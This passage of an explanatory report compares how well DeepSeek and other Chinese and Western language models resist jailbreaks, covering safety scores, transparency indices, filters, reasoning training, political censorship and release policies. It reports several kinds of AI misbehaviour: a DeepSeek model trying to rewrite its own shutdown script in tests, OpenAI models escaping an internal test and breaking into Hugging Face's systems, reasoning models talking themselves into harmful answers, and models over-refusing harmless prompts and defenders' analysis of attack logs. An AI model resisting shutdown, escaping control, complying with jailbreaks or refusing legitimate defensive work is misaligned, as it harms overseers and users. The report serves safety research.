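| Model | Safety score without filter | Safety score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning and answer graded | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, only the answer graded | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |

For comparison, GPT-4o scored 72.7, Qwen2.5 72B 83.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.3 and o1 84.0. The copyright requests that DeepSeek blames for R1's low score make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests. If DeepSeek used the full set, those requests could account for at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost, and R1 would still have failed more than half of the other requests.

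### Stanford's transparency scores

In December 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores companies on what they disclose. It covered DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time. Twelve of the indicators in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* concern risks, safeguards and the conditions for release. DeepSeek earned two of the twelve points, one for listing the risks it considers and one for naming reinforcement learning as a safeguard. The table compares five of the indicators with what DeepSeek has published.

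| Indicator | Point | What DeepSeek has published |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the risks considered | Yes | A list of risks, including misuse |
| Measures the risks and publishes results at release | No | Results in *Nature*, eight months after release |
| Names outside evaluators who tested before release | No | Scores from an independent platform, recorded after release |
| Reports results before and after safety training | No | Results with and without the filter |
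| States thresholds for stopping a release | No | Risk tiers, in December 2026 |

DeepSeek's zero for measuring risks is fair, because the indicator requires results at the time of release and DeepSeek published R1's jailbreak figures eight months later, in the *Nature* supplement. Stanford CRFM comments that DeepSeek provided no information about risk evaluations. This is wrong if it means that none existed by the time of the report, which cites the supplement in its section on data.

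The most important score of zero for judging robustness training is the one for disclosing results before and after safety training. In the report's invented example of an answer that would earn the point, a developer's attack success rate on HarmBench's cybersecurity requests falls from 0.56 to 0.10 after training. Those two figures would show the effect of the training, whereas DeepSeek's comparison shows only the effect of the filter.

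### Releases without published tests

DeepSeek's supplement is an exception among Chinese releases. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report.

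| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some statement on safety that SemiAnalysis could not match to a specific model. The study counts every release equally, whether flagship or minor variant, so companies that publish many small models lower the average. A published safety result also may not involve jailbreaks. The 3.6% figure shows that Chinese developers disclose very little, but without an equivalent count for American and European companies, it cannot show that they disclose less.

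The companies vary in what they publish. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results on safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2. Moonshot published scores for its removal of cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but those scores measure the model's capabilities rather than how well it refuses.

### Why silence is weak evidence

A company that publishes no safety tests may still have done safety work. The best example is GLM-5.2, which refused most malicious cyber requests under public jailbreaks in CAISI's tests, even though Z.ai had published nothing comparable. Conversely, DeepSeek published more about R1 than most Chinese developers publish about their models, yet an old public jailbreak still worked on its later V4-Pro.

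How much silence reveals depends on how often companies that do the work keep quiet about it. Let *p* be the probability, before looking at any documents, that a developer did little robustness training. Let *q* be the chance that a developer which did a lot would publish nothing, and assume that one which did little would always publish nothing. After finding no disclosure, the probability that the developer did little is

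*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

If the chance that a developer did no serious safety work starts at 50%, and 90% of developers that do such work stay silent about it, a developer's silence raises that chance to only 53%. If 20% stay silent, it rises to 83%. Nobody knows the true value of this share, *q*, for Chinese companies. But if even a modest share of the 813 undocumented releases had serious safety work behind them, silence is common among developers that do the work, and is therefore weak evidence that a developer did none.

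Developers that do robustness training have ordinary reasons not to publish it. A detailed account could help attackers find what the training missed, and a poor result is bad publicity. China Economic Review also notes that the companies could have run tests privately.

Outside organizations also test Chinese models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that it released new results every quarter, whereas another Chinese benchmark, SuperCLUE-Safety, had not tested a new batch of models since January 2024. CAICT's 2026 round includes tests of coding models and AI agents, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Like all outside tests, these do not explain how the models were trained.

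### Western developers and the missing budgets

Western companies are not consistently transparent either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new indicators and newly included companies may explain part of the drop. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety, ranked in the middle. The paper suggests that large companies want to avoid ranking very low but have little incentive to rank high. Developers of open models scored above average, but because the index measures disclosure, this doesn't show that their models resist attacks better.

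The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which used evidence up to November 2025, found that even the best-performing companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and that the rest of the industry was far behind on basic transparency.

OpenAI's test of retraining gpt-oss as an attacker would is the most useful Western disclosure to compare with DeepSeek's. OpenAI published the test at release and measured what happened once the refusals were gone. DeepSeek's supplement includes no such measurement.

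No developer appears to publish a budget for robustness training. DeepSeek's supplement includes a table of R1's training costs, but it breaks them down by training stage and lists no separate amount for safety. Stanford's indicators on risks and safeguards do not cover spending, so a developer could score perfectly on them without disclosing it.

Training delays are the closest thing to a published measure of what developers give up for robustness. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to allow more time for safeguards. Lost time matters to companies in a race, but neither company has linked the delays specifically to jailbreak robustness.

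### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy on severe risks. In it, the company defends open weights, saying they speed up research and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). This partly answers complaints about secrecy, since outsiders can test downloaded weights without the company's permission, but they cannot learn from those tests how the company trained the model.

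DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It treats offering a hosted service and releasing weights as separate decisions. Liu reports that DeepSeek must test every model meant for open release without the filters that protect its own service. Without such filters, R1 gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbreak prompts.

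The difference also matters beyond jailbreaks. According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI had found about a week earlier that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them.

How strictly DeepSeek reviews a release depends on how capable the model is compared with others:

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
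|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | As for L2, plus a demonstrated margin of safety |

An ethics committee approves releases in the upper two tiers. It has at least seven members from management, security, legal and technical teams, and can invite outside experts. According to Ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will also evaluate how well its safeguards work, and may delay a release or remove a dangerous ability if the remaining risk is too high.

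Testing without filters is clearly better than relying on filtered scores, but it is less demanding than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, in which the company also trained the model not to refuse. The policy requires DeepSeek to record an L3 model's margin of safety internally. Unless the company publishes that record, outsiders will have to take the result on trust.

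## Whether the gaps show how much developers invested

Developers do not publish their robustness budgets, so outsiders can only infer them from test results. Several experienced testers think that differences in robustness mostly reflect differences in effort. The evidence partly supports this view, but it shows more clearly how much attention a developer gave to attacks than how much money it spent.

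### The argument from effort

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to the effort and resources put into developing, testing and deploying them. The main alternative explanation it considers is capability, since a more capable model might be better at recognizing a disguised request. But capability explained only about 10% of the variation in the institute's competition data, and it cannot explain why one model was far harder to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other purposes.

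FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". It says weak models fail against attacks other companies already block, and every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence. It credits the best safeguards to more than a year of steady investment.

DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice-president, made a similar argument about DeepSeek-R1 to WIRED in early 2025. He said that R1 might have been cheaper to build but that "the investment has perhaps not gone into" working out what safety measures it needed. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes him and Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI, who said many of the jailbreaks that worked on R1 had been public for years.

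The institute's opinion deserves the most weight because its staff help companies test their defences and can see some of the work behind them. Davies, who makes the same argument, leads the institute's red team, so the two opinions are not independent. Neither gives spending figures. The weak correlation with capability leaves about 90% of the variation in robustness unexplained, and effort is only one possible cause. Effort may not explain the biology result either, since the institute notes that subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend.

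### Spread within and between groups

If country or openness determined robustness, scores would differ between groups but be similar within each group. The scores in each row below come from a single test.

| Test and measure | Models | What they share | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, ASR | DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights | 100% and 96% |
| Cisco, ASR | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | American, closed | 86% and 36% |
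| Timm and colleagues, share of expert-guided attacks that were universal jailbreaks | Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 | American, closed | 77% and 0% |
| DeepSeek, unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts | R1 (no filter) and Qwen2.5 72B | Chinese, open weights | 85.9% and 29.7% |
| CAISI 2026, misuse tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | Chinese, open weights | GLM-5.2 "potentially more robust" |
| CAISI 2025, malicious requests answered | R1-0528 and American reference models | No single property | 94% and 8% |

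The largest gap, 86 points, is between a Chinese model and American ones. But DeepSeek was the only Chinese developer in that test. In DeepSeek's own test, another Chinese open-weight model did 56 points better than R1. The American closed models in the table differ from each other by 50 and 77 points.

The aiXamine benchmark by Deniz and colleagues can be used to compare whole groups of models, based on the eleven well-known models whose scores appeared earlier.

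| Group | Models | Average share of safe answers | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, closed | 6 | 71.9% | 51 points |
| American, open weights | 3 | 71.1% | 44 points |
| Chinese, open weights | 2 | 75.7% | 48 points |

The group averages are within five points of each other, while models in the same group differ by 44 points or more. Eleven models of different ages are too few for precise averages, but the differences within groups are so much larger than those between groups that country or openness probably doesn't determine the score. Investment could explain the differences within groups, but so could developers' skill, priorities and training methods.

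### Openness of the weights

Open-weight models do not consistently do worse than closed ones, which suggests that openness is not the main cause of the gaps. The security vendor F5 publishes the CASI index, in which a higher score means a more secure model. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) gave 98.0 to Claude Fable 5, 94.7 to NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron-3 Ultra and 93.2 to the largest open-weight Qwen3.5 model. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave 93.1 to Claude Sonnet 5 and 16.3 to Grok 4.3, both closed American models.

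Openness may still matter somewhat. In another article on the index, F5 Labs reports that four of the ten most capable models are open-weight, and that three of those four ranked in the bottom third for security. The three include DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranked 22nd out of 31, and GLM-5.2, which ranked 24th, so F5's test does not reproduce the lead that CAISI found for GLM-5.2.

Openness may reduce the incentive to invest. A developer that releases its weights knows that anyone can remove the refusals, so it gains less from making them robust. If so, openness and low investment would be parts of the same explanation of the gaps.

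### Filters on closed services

If outer filters caused the gaps, models would score much more alike without the filters. Filters have a large effect. DeepSeek's own filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts from 85.9% to 4.3%, a bigger change than most of the gaps between developers.

Filters do not explain all of the gaps. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 were 50 points apart when DeepSeek tested both without a filter. OpenAI's service let through most direct requests about chemical weapons and explosives, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol on those subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on DeepSeek's own API, where the company could have used any filter it chose.

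Filters also cost money to build and run, so a closed model's good score may be evidence that its developer invested in safeguards as a whole, even when it is poor evidence of how well the developer trained the weights.

### Reasoning training that weakens refusals

Cisco suspected that DeepSeek's training methods had damaged R1's safety. If so, a model could stop refusing harmful requests even if its developer hadn't cut its safety budget. Researchers have since tested this by comparing models before and after reasoning training.

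*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three reasoning models that different teams had made from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions and scored 40.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The researchers then trained each reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short refusals.

| Reasoning model | Harmful answers | After refusal training | GPQA score | After refusal training |
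|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 60.4% | 0.8% | 58.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 50.7% | 6.3% | 55.6% | 40.4% |
| LIMO | 29.5% | 1.2% | 49.5% | 34.9% |

Reasoning training made all three models more harmful. Refusal training reversed this in about ten minutes on eight GPUs, but it also erased the gains in science.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied how the refusals fail by giving 313 plainly harmful requests to a range of models trained on mathematics, code or similar subjects. The original models complied less than 5% of the time and the reasoning versions 60% to 95% of the time. When asked to classify the requests, the reasoning models still classified at least 95% of them as unsafe, but their reasoning often assumed an innocent purpose, such as that someone asking how to steal card details was a security tester.

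Yong and Bach's remedy had much smaller drawbacks than Huang and colleagues'. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data raised one model's refusal rate above 95% while preserving its reasoning ability.

The damage to safety may depend on the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning on worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewards only answers verified as correct. Fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

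Their mathematical argument treats an answer as the result of one of many possible lines of reasoning, *r*. Let *g*(*r*) be the chance that *r* leads to a correct answer and *s*(*r*) the chance that it leads to a safe one. Training multiplies the probability of each line by a weight *w*(*r*) = exp(*g*(*r*)/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The average level of safety then changes by no more than

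|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*]

Here Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over the original model's lines of reasoning. If the lines that earn rewards are no more or less safe than the others, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. Reinforcement learning reduces safety only if the lines that earn rewards also tend to be less safe.

That condition may often not hold in practice. Yong and Bach also saw the problem in models trained only by reinforcement learning. Some of Cho and colleagues' models refused little even before this training, so their refusals had little room to fall. One already gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in the largest test set. In the models that had already learned to follow instructions, reinforcement learning on mathematics slightly increased harmful answers in that set, from 14.3% to 17.1% for a small model and from 9.9% to 11.0% for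 a larger one.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, found that safety scores fell from 80% to 20% in distilled models. But models fine-tuned on reasoning examples refused 83% of harmless ethics questions, up from 0.5% before fine-tuning. Reasoning training can therefore make models refuse too often or too rarely.

Reasoning at the time of use seems to matter much less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, with reasoning on and off. Their non-compliance rates changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

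Reasoning training thus plausibly explains how R1 lost refusals, but not why DeepSeek released it in that state. If 50 examples can restore most refusals, a small budget is a poor reason for not restoring them. However, Huang and colleagues and Yong and Bach measured refusals of undisguised requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every such request and still failed under attack, so a cheap fix for those refusals may do little for jailbreak robustness.

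### Political content and Chinese rules

Chinese developers may have put their effort into refusing different kinds of content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites older legal bases for such restrictions, the 2017 Cybersecurity Law and 2020 provisions on online content. It describes companies applying the restrictions both in training and through API filters.

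This explanation predicts strict refusals on Chinese politics alongside weaker ones on weapons and crime. R1 fits that prediction well. Its weights offered little resistance to jailbreaks, but its political censorship persisted across languages and carried over into models distilled from it, so at least some of the censorship was in the weights too.

Newer models also show this emphasis on politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared requests involving benign claims with requests involving the kind of claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the benign group and 18% of the critical group. Compliance was 55 percentage points lower on the critical group for V4 Pro and 64 points lower for Kimi K3, and Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts. For ten of the 19 models tested, the drop was less than 10 points.

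Liu and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a more controlled experiment. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. It is less certain whether Chinese models are stricter about politics in general, relative to other harmful requests. The estimated difference from American models was 18.4 points, but it was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

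Political priorities still cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro refuse nearly all direct requests about weapons, so their developers did train them to refuse on that subject. Political priorities also don't explain why some American and French models are easy to jailbreak, since the Chinese rules were not written for them.

Models that often refuse requests on a subject are also not necessarily robust to jailbreaks on it. In preliminary results on political requests, Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to jailbreak by rewording. They compare such refusals to censorship that uses inconvenience to deter most people but doesn't stop determined ones. A company that mainly wants to keep ordinary users from seeing forbidden answers may have little reason to train its models against skilled attackers.

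### A deliberate choice to refuse less

A developer might want its model to refuse less. Such a model would answer many harmful requests without a jailbreak and would rarely refuse harmless ones. R1 fits this description. It refused only 0.5% of the harmless prompts in FORTRESS and gave unsafe answers to nearly half of the plain harmful requests in Zhou and colleagues' largest test.

V4-Pro, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the weakest models against jailbreaks in FAR.AI's 2026 tests, but they refused all or nearly all direct requests, so their developers evidently wanted them to refuse.

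A developer may accept weak robustness because stronger safeguards annoy legitimate users. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a small distilled R1 model refused 1.6% of harmless prompts, while two safety-trained versions of it refused 36.4% and 41.2%. The refusal rate on harmless prompts can be much lower, as it was for Claude 4 Opus in FORTRESS, but keeping it low takes skill.

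Developers are most likely to be lenient on purpose in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. That may be why neither GLM-5.2 nor gpt-oss refused hacking tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, showed a downside of strict cyber safeguards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous AI agent that broke in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The agent left a log of more than 17,000 events.

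Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Self-hosting also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

A few days later, OpenAI announced that the attackers were two of its own models, according to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was an even more capable model. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), an opinion article that mainly argues that closed models are not inherently safer, reports that the two models had escaped from an internal test.

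David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models they can use without anyone's permission. SC Media quotes a security specialist who still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to examine attack code.

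Delangue's business depends on open models, and Hugging Face wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company did not name the models that failed. It ran GLM-5.2 without a provider's filter, so the incident cannot show that GLM-5.2 was better at distinguishing defenders from attackers. Z.ai's hosted service might have blocked the same log.

There is a stronger case against assuming that closed models are safer. In the same month that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI named the model as one of the attackers. Jailbreak tests measure whether a model helps a malicious user, not what it does when it acts as an agent. Closed models can also lose their advantage if the provider sells fine-tuning. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes harmfulness scores near 100% for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and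 the open-weight R1 after they were fine-tuned to obey jailbreaks.

The American government had given companies a strong reason to be strict. According to Forlini, the government used export controls in June to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak in Fable's cyber safeguards. It also initially asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were robust. If the threat of such restrictions led companies to tighten their filters, part of the American advantage in cybersecurity reflects government pressure rather than a greater willingness to invest.

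### Changes within one developer

Comparing successive models from one company avoids several of these complications, because the models share a country, a management and usually a release policy. The clearest case is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where *Security Stress Test* found that an old public jailbreak still worked. DeepSeek had evidently worked on getting the model to refuse plainly worded harmful requests, but not on blocking this jailbreak.

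This supports the argument from effort, but money is unlikely to have been the obstacle, since DeepSeek could have blocked one known text on its own API for almost nothing. More likely, nobody at the company was looking for such attacks, or fixing them was not a priority.

xAI's models show what narrow effort can look like. Timm and colleagues' expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the newer model had about as many as before or more. A general gain in capability would probably have helped in every subject, so xAI seems to have strengthened biology in particular. The improvement may have come from a filter, since xAI's service blocked 82% of direct biology requests.

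Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were 60 points apart in Cisco's test. The UK AI Security Institute notes that companies decide which of their systems get their most advanced safeguards. A poor score for one model is therefore weak evidence about what its developer could do.

Companies can also respond quickly when someone shows them a problem. After FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people of harmful ideas, newer versions tried much less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. FAR.AI did not test jailbreaks in that work, and the companies may have planned the changes anyway.

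### Money, robustness spending and skill

"Investment" can mean a developer's total spending, its spending on robustness, or how well it uses that money. If one company spends $1 billion on a model and 0.1% of that on robustness, and another spends $50 million and 2%, both spend $1 million on robustness. The one with the better methods will probably have the safer model.

A developer's total spending is a poor guide to how well its models resist jailbreaks. R1 was cheap to train and did badly, which fits Sampath's argument, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly in the same test. FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro for an average of $278, even though Google is one of the richest companies in the world.

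Testing whether the gaps reflect investment would require knowing how much each company spent on robustness in particular, which nobody outside the companies can observe. Robustness can also become less expensive to achieve, because later developers can copy published methods, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI had to develop some of their defences. Alibaba could therefore have made Qwen3.5 far more robust than its predecessors without spending more.

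How developers do safety training can matter more than how much they invest in it. Huang and colleagues also trained s1.1 on 1,000 refusals with long reasoning instead of the short ones. This took 47% more computing time, and the model gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% after training on the short refusals, though it kept much more of its reasoning ability. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared two training methods using the same safety data. Fine-tuning made the model safer and left its mathematical reasoning about the same, while reinforcement learning improved both.

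Some of the work does not appear in a developer's budget, because the UK institute's staff have helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and fix jailbreaks at public expense. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team shares its findings with companies so that they can try to fix the problems.
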